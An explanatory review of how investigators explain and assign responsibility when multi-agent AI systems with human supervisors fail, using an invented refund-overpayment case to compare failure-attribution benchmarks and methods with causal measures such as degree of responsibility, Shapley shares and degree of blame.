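# Explaining and assigning responsibility for failures in systems of people and AI agents

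## People and AI agents in one system, and the senses of responsibility

A mixed system is one in which people and AI components each have roles and depend on one another's work. Most of the AI components are AI agents, which are software systems, usually built around a language model, that choose and take actions to complete a task. One agent may plan, another carry out the plan, and a third check the result before a person approves it. Conventional programs often take part as well, and "component" means anything in the system that acts, human or not. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the AI under its own authority.

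Systems of interacting software agents are older than language models. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) reviews more than three decades of research in which designers wrote out each agent's goals, the meaning of its messages and the rules of its organisation. Agents built on language models mostly exchange ordinary sentences and have few such explicit structures. This causes practical problems when one agent produces a bad result. Other agents may act on it, and the user may notice only many steps later, when somebody has to work out what went wrong and which actions to undo. People who investigate such failures disagree about where the failure lies, whether the agents' intentions matter to explaining it, and who should answer for it.

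### The refund example

The following case is invented. A company uses AI agents to handle refund claims, with one human supervisor. A customer claims $50.

1. An intake agent records the amount as "5000", meaning cents, and writes no unit.
2. A decision agent reads the figure as $5,000 and approves it.
3. A checking agent compares the decision with the same record and passes it.
4. A human supervisor approves. The supervisor has 400 cases in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each.
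5. A payment agent pays $5,000.

The company has paid a hundred times what the customer asked for, but no single step looks bizarre. Many programs store money in cents, and the decision matched the record.

### Roles and who can fill them

A role is a position in the system, defined by its tasks, powers, information and duties, regardless of who or what fills it. The checking role in the refund example has a task (compare the decision with the record), a power (hold the case back) and a source of information (the intake agent's record). A role's powers are limited. In an example from Dignum and Dignum, a manager can ask a secretary to bring coffee to a meeting, but not to the manager's home.

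Designers of AI systems often borrow the roles of their agents from human workplaces. *Aime* (2025) describes two multi-agent frameworks, MetaGPT and ChatDev, that simulate a software company with agents as "product manager" or "engineer". The idea of separating a role from the agent who holds it is older. Ferber, Gutknecht and Michel (2003), in *From Agents to Organizations*, made it a design principle to assume nothing about the agents' cognitive capabilities. Their model uses only agent, group and role as basic notions. *Towards an ABM on Proactive Community Adaptation for Climate Change* (2025), which uses this model, describes a role as an abstract functional position with responsibilities, constraints an agent must satisfy to take it on, and benefits for doing so. Dignum, Meyer and colleagues, in *An Organization-oriented Model for Agent Societies*, likewise separate the model of roles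 and rules from the model of the actual agents who enact the roles.

*Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) defines an organisation as a tuple (R, μ, κ, ρ), where R is the set of roles, the function μ assigns a language model to each role, κ is the coordination mechanism, and ρ records who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. Changing μ for one role gives that role a different model without requiring any change to the team's procedure. The definition covers only language models, but it would also describe mixed systems if μ could assign people to roles.

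A person and an AI agent can fill the same role because the other components depend on that role only through what they exchange with it. If a human clerk in the intake role types "5000", the decision agent receives the same input as it would from an AI agent that entered "5000".

Swapping a person for an agent in a role has limits. *A Logic of Agent Organizations* (2018) allows an agent to play a role only if it has the capabilities the role needs. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) adds that a system of language-model agents is fundamentally different from a human organisation, since the agents have no bodies or human life history. A human clerk in the decision role would see the same bare "5000" as an agent but might telephone the customer.

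*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) objects to the whole approach. It argues that a role, for an agent built on a language model, is a "computational function activated by task context", which the agent can drop without losing anything, and that fixing roles in advance imposes human limitations on agents that don't have them. However, its own results do not favour unlimited freedom, since a protocol with near-total autonomy scored 0.503 on the paper's quality measure, against 0.724 in the pilot for a protocol with bounded autonomy. The objection is also about how to get good work out of agents, whereas to explain a finished run, an investigator needs to know only which role each component was playing at the time. Duties are more of a problem, because a duty that exists before anything goes wrong needs a holder whom people can name beforehand, and a role that appears halfway through a run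 has no such holder.

### Three questions about a failure

It helps to keep apart what happened, why it happened and who should answer for it.

The main evidence of what happened is the trace, which is the record of the run's messages, actions, tool outputs and any written reasoning the system kept. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) recommends labelling each step with the agent that performed it and the role it was playing, so that users can see which steps to check more closely. It also warns that a complete list can defeat its purpose, as in ChatGPT's Agent mode, which displays more steps than users can review. A list of five lines would be enough for the refund.

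Those five lines don't answer the second question. The reason could be the missing unit, the decision agent's reading, the check against the same record, or the 72 seconds.

Answering the third question requires a standard as well as facts. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026), which considers multi-agent systems that may include people, distinguishes asking who caused a failure from asking who should pay for it. It also gives an invented case in which an inquiry answers the second question with almost no need to ask the third. After an earthquake, a delivery robot takes a detour to let a rescue robot through, meets an uncharted hazard and arrives hours late. The human operator asks each robot for an account and learns that a rule allowed the delivery robot to request a new aerial survey only if its map was at least a day old. The map was two hours old. The operator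 changes the rule and sends the supplies another way. Later, some mapping drones stop working, and the inquiry traces the failure to the operator, who had postponed their maintenance without consulting a technician.

### Four senses of "responsible"

The vocabulary of the third question is inconsistent. Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of the term. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) clarify the vocabulary somewhat with the formula "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". A can be an AI-based system, an individual human or an institution, and they allow for human-AI teams as a further kind of actor. O can be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence, so responsibility for the missing unit is distinct from responsibility for the $5,000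 payment. They distinguish four senses of "is responsible for", which derive from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one is at fault. For Porter and colleagues, A need only be a cause, not the main one. They suggest that a cause must be a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a group of conditions that together bring about the outcome but would not do so without that element. The five steps of the refund form such a set. If payment requires both the checking agent's pass and the supervisor's approval, removing any one step stops the $5,000 payment. All five components are therefore causes. If the set also includes the design of the record, then whoever designed it with no place for the unit is a cause too. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) similarly extends responsibility in general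 to those who design, deploy, regulate and use AI systems.

Role responsibility means the duties that come with a position, set before anything goes wrong. Porter and colleagues include tasks, moral duties and legal duties, and they hold that an AI system can have only tasks. People and agents are therefore only partly interchangeable. When a company moves the decision role from a clerk to an AI agent, the task moves too, but any moral or legal duty must rest with a person or institution, and the company may never have decided which one.

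A role can also be unfair to its holder. Porter and colleagues propose that a role responsibility should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the holder's abilities and support, and compatible with the holder's other duties. The supervisor's role does badly on achievability at least. Seventy-two seconds may be enough to confirm that a form is complete, but it is hardly enough to work out how the amount was reached, and a daily quota of 400 discourages care. *Towards AI as Colleagues* (2025) cites research which found that using people only as reviewers creates risks, including to the quality of decisions.

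Blameworthiness means deserving blame, which usually requires knowing what one was doing and having control over it. Porter and colleagues' nearest term is "moral accountability". It requires that the actor caused the occurrence, could in practice have done otherwise, and could have foreseen the consequences. The actor must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people can generally expect from one another.

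Porter and colleagues apply this to an invented collision at sea. A remote operator loses the connection to a crewless ship just before steering it clear of another vessel. The ship's own collision-avoidance system takes over but fails to identify the vessel in time, partly because salt covers its cameras, and several sailors die. The failure to send the steering command does not count against the operator, who had no means of sending it. If the operator could have warned the other crew and did not, that separate omission may well count. The ship's owner, who could have had the cameras cleaned and could foresee the danger, is also a plausible candidate for blame. In the refund example, the same questions about the supervisor would be what the screen showed and whether the supervisor could realistically have sent a case back at that pace. They warn that the nearest human is often blamed for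 a failure of the wider system, an effect called the "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that takes the impact.

Porter and colleagues exclude AI systems from this sense of responsibility because, in their view, such systems cannot choose not to act as they do. By contrast, Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022), in *Responsibility of AI Systems*, consider whether the software driving a car could itself be responsible for hitting a pedestrian. They treat a lack of alternatives or information as a possible excuse for the software, much as for a human driver, and leave the verdict in practice to the courts.

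Liability is a legal obligation to pay or be punished for a harm. In negligence, the form of civil liability that Porter and colleagues discuss in most detail, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Criminal liability usually also requires a state of mind such as intention or recklessness. A party can be liable without being blameworthy; for example, an employer may have to pay for a wrong that an employee committed. In the refund example, the company lost its own money, so a dispute over liability would start only if it tried to recover the sum, perhaps from the firm that supplied the agents.

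Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility and a relevant duty or standard as necessary for both liability and blameworthiness, but neither condition as sufficient. They make this point against the habit in safety work of avoiding the word "cause". NHS England, for example, advises investigators of patient-safety incidents not to use the word because people associate it with blame. If causing something is only one of several conditions for blame, investigators have less reason to avoid the word. It also follows that every component can be a cause of a failure while nobody meets all the conditions for blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap when it seems that someone ought to answer for the failure.

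### Functional and intentional explanation

A functional explanation of behaviour describes what each role does in the system and how the roles interact. An intentional explanation describes an agent's goals, beliefs and reasons. For the third step of the refund, a functional explanation is that the checking role compared the decision with the record it was based on, so a fault in the record could not appear as a mismatch. An intentional explanation is that the checking agent wanted to catch wrong payments and believed the record was correct.

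The two kinds of explanation require different evidence. A functional explanation can rely on the observable behaviour of components. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022), for example, describes organisational design as relating an organisation's structure to its agents' externally observable behaviour. Intentions are harder to establish. In the older belief-desire-intention designs, an investigator could look up an agent's beliefs and goals because the program stored them as such, but with agents built on language models, as Dignum and Dignum note, observers infer them from behaviour. Yet intentions matter a good deal in deciding who should answer for a failure. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that courts treat a premeditated act differently from a mistake, and argues that AI systems behave in a "functionally intentional" way when they pursue an objective, whatever one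 thinks about machine consciousness.

### Five views

Writers on failures in mixed systems take five main positions, and some hold more than one of them.

- A failure belongs to one component at one step, and the investigator's task is to find that step in the trace.
- Responsibility is a share of causation, and the investigator's task is to work out how much each component contributed.
- Roles and interactions explain failures, so the place to look is the arrangement of positions and what passes between them.
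- Agents' intentions must be part of the explanation, including what each agent was trying to achieve and what it took to be true.
- People and firms answer for duties set in advance, whichever component went wrong.

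## The view that a failure belongs to one component at one step

The best reason for holding that a failure belongs to one component at one step is that a repair has to change something in particular, such as an agent's instructions, a tool or the layout of a record. A trace can often show where to make that change. An engineer who knows only that the system overpaid has no obvious place to start, but once they learn that the intake agent left out the unit, they can add a currency field to the refund record.

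Locating the cause of a failure by hand is slow. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts diagnose 184 failed runs, which took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes a run. If an agent had searched the web, the experts had to visit the same sites to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Zhang and colleagues proposed having a language model identify the component and the step in a trace that caused a failure, a task they called automated failure attribution.

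### Two definitions of the guilty step

Formally, a trace τ is a sequence of steps, and exactly one agent acts at each step. Let Z(τ) = 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Given a trace with Z(τ) = 1, the task is to name a pair (i\*, t\*), the agent and the step. Researchers have two definitions of the right pair. (Calling the step "guilty" implies no blame, only that the definition picks it out.)

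Zhang and colleagues define it by a counterfactual. Take a mistake at step t, keep everything before it, replace the mistake with a correct action and let the later steps change accordingly. If the new run τ′ succeeds, so that Z(τ′) = 0, the mistake is a "decisive error". When several mistakes pass this test, the guilty step is the earliest of them:

t\* = min { t : correcting the mistake at step t turns failure into success }

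Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the point of no return:

t\* = min { t : every feasible continuation after step t fails }

Under this definition, the failure isn't assigned to an early mistake if a later component could still correct it. In the paper's example, an agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier whose job is to catch invented facts lets it through, so the failure is assigned to the verifier's step.

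The two definitions give different answers for the refund. If the intake agent had written "$50", the decision agent would have approved $50 and the company would have paid the right amount. Correcting step 2, 3 or 4 would also have stopped the $5,000 payment, but step 1 comes first, so the failure belongs to step 1 under the first definition. Under the second definition, the run is still recoverable after step 1, because the decision agent could ask about the unit, and after steps 2 and 3, because the checking agent and then the supervisor could hold the case back. If the payment agent can refuse, the run stays recoverable until the payment is made, and the failure belongs to step 5. If it cannot refuse, the failure belongs to the supervisor's approval at step 4.

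So under one definition the failure belongs to a piece of software at the start of the process, and under the other it may belong to the only human involved. Both definitions can be useful, because the first finds where the error entered, which helps an engineer prevent it, and the second finds the last safeguard that failed. However, the second depends heavily on what "feasible" means. The supervisor has the power to refuse, but almost no time to notice the missing unit. If a feasible continuation had to be realistic, failure would already be inevitable after step 3 and would belong to the checking agent. But Chen and colleagues' formula requires only a valid continuation, however unlikely.

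### The Who&When benchmark

Most later work starts from Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues built from the 184 failed runs that their experts diagnosed. The tasks are real-world questions from two existing benchmarks, GAIA and AssistantBench. For 126 of the runs, an algorithm called CaptainAgent assembled a separate team of agents for each question. These runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

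The experts labelled the traces in three rounds. In the first, they divided the traces among themselves, named an agent, a step and a reason for each, and marked each answer as certain or uncertain. Each expert was uncertain about 15% to 30% of their answers. In the second round, they discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed. In the third, each expert checked another's labels.

The experts' written guideline doesn't quite match the formal definition. They were to choose the single agent directly responsible "in your mind" or, if several agents had made mistakes, the one whose mistake was most serious. They then chose one of that agent's steps. The formal definition instead selects the earliest decisive error, however slight. In the refund example, that error is the intake agent's, but an expert following the guideline might well decide that the decision agent made the more serious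 mistake by assuming dollars. The experts also relied on reading, without re-running the systems, to judge what a correction would have changed.

Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of prompting a language model to do the same job:

- **All-at-once:** the model reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step.
- **Step-by-step:** the model reads the trace one step at a time and stops at the first step it judges mistaken.
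- **Binary search:** the model says which half of the trace contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

With GPT-4o, all-at-once named the right agent most often (53.5%), and step-by-step named the right step most often (14.2%). Both figures are averages over the short and long traces, with and without giving the model the correct answer to the original question. On the short traces, all-at-once was worse than random choice at finding the step. Zhang and colleagues suggest that judging an agent requires the full context, while models have trouble retrieving one detail from a long text. They also combined the two methods, using all-at-once to choose the agent and step-by-step to search only that agent's steps. This raised step accuracy on the long traces from 7.9% to 12.3%, but the model had to read about 149,000 tokens (word fragments) instead of 88,000.

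### How a newer method traces an error

Many later methods try to separate an error from the steps after it that only pass it on. One is EMFA, which Liao, Zhai and colleagues built around the first definition in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Its five stages would apply to the refund roughly as follows.

1. **Find where the failure shows.** A language model works out from the original request alone what success requires. EMFA then searches backwards through the last five steps for the one that delivers the result, which here is a payment of $5,000 on a claim for $50.
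2. **Map the flow of information.** The model groups the steps into subtasks and draws an arrow wherever one step uses what another produced. Arrows run from the intake agent's "5000" to the decision agent and the checking agent.
3. **Follow the error.** EMFA traces the arrows back from the payment to collect the steps that fed into it. The model then reads those steps in order and marks where a deviation enters and where later steps pass it on, change it or correct it. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat an attempt without making progress, but the refund has none.
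4. **Draw up a shortlist.** The model chooses at most two candidates from the flow of information and two from the loops. It prefers the earliest uncorrected deviation. A later step qualifies if it adds a new error, changes the old one substantially or makes a consequential decision. Step 1 would qualify, and probably step 2, where a bare number became dollars.
5. **Choose one.** The model judges whether a minimal repair of each candidate would have prevented the failure. If more than one repair would have worked, fixed rules decide, and they separate the step that introduced an error from steps that only carried it out. Step 1 would probably win.

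Accuracy on long traces depends mostly on tracing the flow of information. When Liao and colleagues removed the branch that does this, step accuracy on those traces fell from 32.8% to 1.7%.

The last stage is open to doubt for two reasons. EMFA never re-runs the failed system, so the counterfactual is only a model's prediction of what would have happened. And when several repairs would work, as in the refund case, EMFA chooses between them using fixed rules that their designers chose before seeing the trace.

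### Accuracy in late 2026

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted several newer models directly on Who&When. The table shows their results and the earlier ones as percentages. In the rows from Zhang and colleagues and from Liao and colleagues, the model did not have the correct answer to the question.

| Method and model | Source | Short traces: agent | Short traces: step | Long traces: agent | Long traces: step |
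|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Zhang and colleagues | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| All-at-once, GPT-4o | Zhang and colleagues | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Step-by-step, GPT-4o | Zhang and colleagues | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Binary search, GPT-4o | Zhang and colleagues | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |
| EMFA, GPT-4o | Liao and colleagues | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| Direct prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol | Zheng and colleagues | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |
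| Direct prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 | Zheng and colleagues | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Direct prompt, Claude Opus 5 | Zheng and colleagues | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

Step accuracy has roughly tripled on the short traces since 2025 and risen by a larger factor on the long ones. A better method with the old model reached about the same accuracy as a simple prompt with new models. It isn't clear that combining the two would add their gains together. Liao and colleagues also ran EMFA with three other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which all stayed near 40% on the short traces, below GPT-4o, perhaps because the prompts happen to suit GPT-4o.

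Small differences in the table mean little. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long traces, half of each group, so the gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in the last column comes from a single trace.

Zheng and colleagues mainly studied why smaller models do badly. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to identify the step responsible for the failure. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the probe was right on 47.6% of the short traces, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. They conclude that the activations encode the location of the error even when the model's answer is wrong. They also found that strengthening the link between the parts of the model that attend to the error and the parts that write the answer raised the model's own accuracy to 30.2%. But unlike the prompted model, the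 probe learned from labelled traces, so some of its lead may come from regularities in the labels.

Scores are much higher on errors that researchers inserted themselves than on natural failures. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained on word and character patterns in labelled traces. It found the exact step in 90.9% of the 6,257 traces in Who&When Pro, a benchmark of deliberately inserted errors, but in only 27.1% of the natural failures from TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues' benchmark. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural model of the same name, trained for this task. Its step accuracy was 63.3% on the paper's own test set, but 18.8% when Duan and colleagues retrained and tested it on TraceElephant.

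An inserted error has a known origin, so the 90.9% is good evidence that a program can usually find the step that caused a failure when one is known to exist. The drop to 27.1% could also have other causes. Traces in Who&When Pro average about six records, compared with 27 steps in TraceElephant, and the classifier had nearly thirty times as many traces to learn from in Who&When Pro.

### Whether there is one step to find

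Low accuracy on natural failures might mean that the models are weak or that many failures have no single right answer. Kim and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. They hired three experts, selected through interviews and trial tasks, to review 289 failed traces independently and mark every step they considered failure-inducing. The experts differed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of what the agents should have done. In one example, an analyst who thinks the agents should have searched the web first faults a step that another analyst accepts because writing code first also seems reasonable to them.

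In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. When they sampled several answers from a model, those answers included steps that different experts had chosen. Accepting more answers is bound to raise scores somewhat, even if the diagnoses are no better.

How much experts agree also depends on what they are asked. In and colleagues deliberately gave their experts no guidance on what a correct run would look like. Chen and colleagues gave their three annotators a definition, the point of no return, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Before any discussion, alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The two results aren't directly comparable, but a shared definition probably removes some of the disagreement, though not all of it.

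Even if experts agreed perfectly, some failures would still depend on several errors together, as in the refund example. Zhang and colleagues and Liao and colleagues both recognise that a trace can contain several decisive errors, and both choose the earliest. That gives a benchmark one answer per trace, but the error at step 1 isn't more of a cause than the error at step 3 just because it came first. An engineer who fixed only the intake agent would leave the weak check in place.

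A different problem arises when a run contains two errors that would each cause failure on their own. Suppose the payment agent also had the wrong customer's account number. Correcting only the amount would send $50 to a stranger, and correcting only the account would send the right customer $5,000, so neither correction alone prevents the failure. Under Liao and colleagues' wording, the later steps unfold after the correction, so no step is decisive. Under Zhang and colleagues' wording, step 1 is decisive again, but only because the later actions are assumed to change "to ensure correctness", which would also correct the account number.

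Chen and colleagues' definition avoids this difficulty, since every failed run has some first point after which nothing could have saved it. Their experiments suggest another difficulty. They tested a suspected step by correcting it and re-running the system, but they checked only the next three steps. They explain that many failures come from the design of the whole system, so even a good correction may not rescue a long run. In such a failure, the step they name is at best where a design fault became visible.

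### Long traces, missing records and people

Locating the step gets harder as traces get longer. Zhang and colleagues divided the long Who&When traces into five groups by length, and in the longest group, of 93 to 130 steps, the step accuracy of all three prompting methods was close to zero. Liao and colleagues report that EMFA stays relatively accurate at finding the step in longer traces, although it is less accurate at naming the agent in some of them.

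Early errors are also harder to locate. In TraceElephant's runs of Magentic-One, attribution found the faulty step in 52% of cases when that step was in the last third of the trace, but in only 8% when it was in the first third. Chen and colleagues think this is because an early mistake, such as a bad division of the task, may have no visible effect until much later. This is a problem for the view, because developers most need help with those cases.

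Attribution accuracy also depends on what the trace contains. Who&When records what each agent produced but not what it received, such as its instructions and the messages it could see. According to Chen and colleagues, this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the 184 cases. To build TraceElephant, which includes these inputs, they recorded every request and response between the agents and their language models in 380 runs, of which 220 failed. With the full record and the correct answer to the task, GPT-4o identified the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases and the step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. When the attribution method had the full record and could also re-run the system with a correction, step accuracy rose to 33.3%.

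These three expert-labelled benchmarks, Who&When, TraceElephant and MP-Bench by In and colleagues, describe no steps performed by a person. The runs come from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and the single-agent programming system SWE-Agent, and the components are language-model agents, software modules and tools. Jiang and colleagues include the user in their model of a trace, but only as the source of the original request. The accuracy figures therefore come from software-only systems, and nobody has established that they hold for systems that also include people.

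Results will probably be worse with people. In the refund example, a typical trace would record the supervisor's step only as "approved", omitting what was on the screen and how many cases were waiting. For an agent, the corresponding information is the input that Chen and colleagues found so important. A program can capture every message an agent receives, but there is no comparable record of what a tired person noticed. On the second definition, the human approval may be the guilty step because it comes last, and the trace would contain little to explain or excuse it.

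### The defenders' replies

One answer from people who use these methods for debugging is that a developer seldom needs the exact step. If a prediction within five steps of the label counts as correct, the all-at-once method scores 43.1% on the long Who&When traces instead of 4.4%. A prediction that close leaves much less to search in a 100-step trace, though five steps either way would cover the whole refund example.

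A stronger reply is that the methods are more reliable over many failures than on any single one. Across the Magentic-One traces, all three prompting methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault. A developer deciding which agent to improve first could use that result even if many of the individual diagnoses were wrong, but it would not help an investigator who has to explain a single accident.

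Defenders can also test an attribution by acting on it. *DoVer*, a debugging method from 2025, edits the suspected step, replays the run from there and checks whether the outcome improves. *DoVer* (2025) also notes that many failures have more than one workable repair, which is a problem for the claim that a failure belongs to one step but not for someone who only needs a repair that works. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* that repeated runs are ruled out in a live system because agents take actions nobody can undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Re-running the refund with the real payment service would pay the customer again.

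Finally, defenders can drop the requirement of a single answer. In and colleagues rank steps by how many experts flagged them, so that a developer can start with those that all the experts flagged. Jiang and colleagues formally define the task to allow several faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps, although in some of their tests they too train their model to find one root agent and one key step. Location is still useful on this looser view, because each entry on the list is a place to make a repair. For the refund, such a list might contain all five steps, but it would not show how much each contributed.

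## The view that responsibility is a share of causation

A failure usually has several causes, and they may not all matter equally. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern give the example of a candidate who wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Every voter helped cause the victory, but each seems less responsible for it than if the result had been 6–5. A list of causes doesn't show this difference, so people who treat responsibility as a share of causation want a number for each component, calculated from what would have happened if components had acted differently. A company could use these numbers to decide which step to repair first, or how to split a loss with its suppliers.

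### Causal models and actual causes

The calculation starts from a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that state how each one depends on the others. Circumstances outside the model fix the starting values. In the refund example, four variables can each equal 1 if a component made its error and 0 if it did not: I (the intake agent leaves out the unit), D (the decision agent reads the figure as dollars), C (the checking agent passes the decision) and S (the supervisor approves). A fifth, L, equals 1 if the company loses the money:

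L = I × D × C × S

The payment agent has no variable here because we assume it pays whatever the supervisor approves. To see what would have happened if the checking agent had held the case back, we set C to 0, change nothing else and calculate L, which becomes 0. The checking agent's pass is therefore a "but-for" cause, because the company would have kept its money but for that pass.

The but-for test misses causes when there are more of them than the outcome needs. In the 11–0 election, no single voter passes the test, because changing one vote still leaves a win of 10–1. In another standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw fails the test, although it broke the bottle.

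The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl deal with both examples by applying the test under altered circumstances. In the version that Chockler and Halpern use, an event is an "actual cause" of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Under some setting of the other variables, called a contingency, the outcome depends on the event. With the event in place, the outcome must still happen under that contingency, even if variables on the path between the two return to their actual values.
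3. The event contains nothing superfluous. Suzy's throwing and sneezing is not a cause, because the throw is enough.

In the election, the contingency is that five other voters switch sides, which makes the remaining votes decisive. The second half of condition 2 rules out Billy. His throw looks like a cause because it would break the bottle if Suzy did not throw. But his rock never actually hit the bottle, and once that fact is restored in the model, his throw no longer breaks the bottle. This works only if the model has a variable for whose rock hit. In a model with variables only for who threw, Billy is as much a cause as Suzy.

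### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern turn this definition into a number. If an event is a cause, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on this event. An event that isn't a cause scores 0. Each voter in the 11–0 election scores 1/6, because k is 5. If the result had been 1,001–0, each would score 1/501. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters scores 1, so the scores need not add up to 1.

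Correcting any one of the first four steps of the refund prevents the loss, so k is 0 for all four components. Each scores 1, and the measure doesn't rank them. Chockler and Halpern also suggest using the degree to measure fault tolerance when a system works properly. A component that scores 1 for the success is a single point of failure, and a score of 1/3 means that the system could survive two failures at once.

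The scores differ when one part of the system can substitute for another. Suppose the company replaces the checking agent with a second supervisor, either supervisor's approval is enough for payment, and both approve. Suppose also that the four errors are independent, so correcting one doesn't change the others. The intake and decision agents still score 1. Each supervisor could have stopped the payment only if the other had also refused, so k is 1 and each supervisor scores 1/2.

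### Shapley shares

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, instead divide responsibility with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out what a group achieves together. Imagine that the components correct their errors one after another, in a random order. In each order, one correction is the first to make the loss avoidable. A component's share is the fraction of orders in which that correction is its own:

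share of i = (1/n!) × the sum, over all orders, of [g(i and those before it) − g(those before it)]

Here n is the number of components, and g equals 1 if a group could have prevented the loss by correcting its own errors and 0 if it could not.

With two agents and two supervisors there are 24 orders. The intake agent makes the difference in the 6 orders where it comes first and in the 4 where it comes second, after one of the supervisors. Its share is 10/24, or 5/12, and the decision agent's is the same. Each supervisor makes the difference in only 2 orders, those where the other supervisor comes first and this one comes second, so each supervisor's share is 1/12.

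A supervisor's score is half the intake agent's on Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, but only a fifth of it on the Shapley value. Baier and colleagues explain that the degree of responsibility depends only on the smallest group a component needs to change the outcome, whereas the Shapley value depends on every such group. In their three-player game, players 1 and 3 could prevent the outcome together, and so could players 2 and 3. Each player has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but player 3, whom both groups need, has a Shapley value of 2/3, and the others have 1/6 each.

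The Shapley shares normally add up to 1, which makes them convenient for dividing a bill. But Baier and colleagues point out that they are unsuitable for comparing different cases. If a company adds another safeguard and that fails too, every share may shrink even though nobody has behaved better.

Both measures also depend on the approval rule and on how the supervisors react to each other. The table gives the scores for four versions of the refund, always starting with the intake agent and the decision agent.

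| Remaining components | Degrees of responsibility | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|
| Checking agent and one supervisor | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Two supervisors, either approval is enough | 1, 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 5/12, 5/12, 1/12, 1/12 |
| Two supervisors, both must approve | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Two supervisors, either approval is enough, second copies first | 1, 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 |

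In the last row, the second supervisor would have refused if the first had, so the first could have prevented the loss alone. The second supervisor's share is 0 because their refusal adds nothing to what any group could achieve. Their degree of responsibility is still 1/2 because Chockler and Halpern allow a contingency in which the first supervisor refuses and the second approves anyway.

Baier and colleagues find a similar effect among bystanders at an accident. Three victims each need a helper, and only the first of four bystanders helps. The other three bystanders each have a causal share of 1/3. But if the fourth would have followed the third's example, the third's share rises to 2/3, and the shares of the second and fourth fall to 1/6 each.

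### What the agent knew

So far, the numbers take no account of what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern handle knowledge with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected its action to have, given what it believed beforehand:

degree of blame = the sum, over the situations the agent considered possible, of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

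They illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. None of them knows who has the live bullets. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. If each marksman thought he had a one in ten chance of firing the fatal shot, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose the refund supervisor believed that one case in a thousand contained an overpayment that a refusal would stop. The supervisor's degree of responsibility for the loss is 1, but the degree of blame for approving is only 1/1,000. If the screen showed a claim for $50 next to a payment of $5,000, a critic could reply that a careful supervisor would have put the probability of such an overpayment close to 1. Chockler and Halpern allow for this reply. In their example, a doctor gives a drug without knowing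 that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 given the doctor's actual beliefs but high given the beliefs that checking the literature and the patient would have produced, and the formula doesn't specify which beliefs to use.

Using beliefs held after the event can give a different sum of money. If a farmer's spraying raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs the neighbour $300, the expected cost of spraying is $30 before anyone is ill. Once the neighbour has a cold, there is a one in three chance that they would not have caught it without the spraying, which suggests damages of $100.

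Dastani and Yazdanpanah read the probabilities as those of the person who assigns responsibility, but Chockler and Halpern's definition uses the beliefs of the agent who acted. That definition makes the degree of blame hard to calculate for an agent built on a language model, because the agent has no list of situations and probabilities for an investigator to consult.

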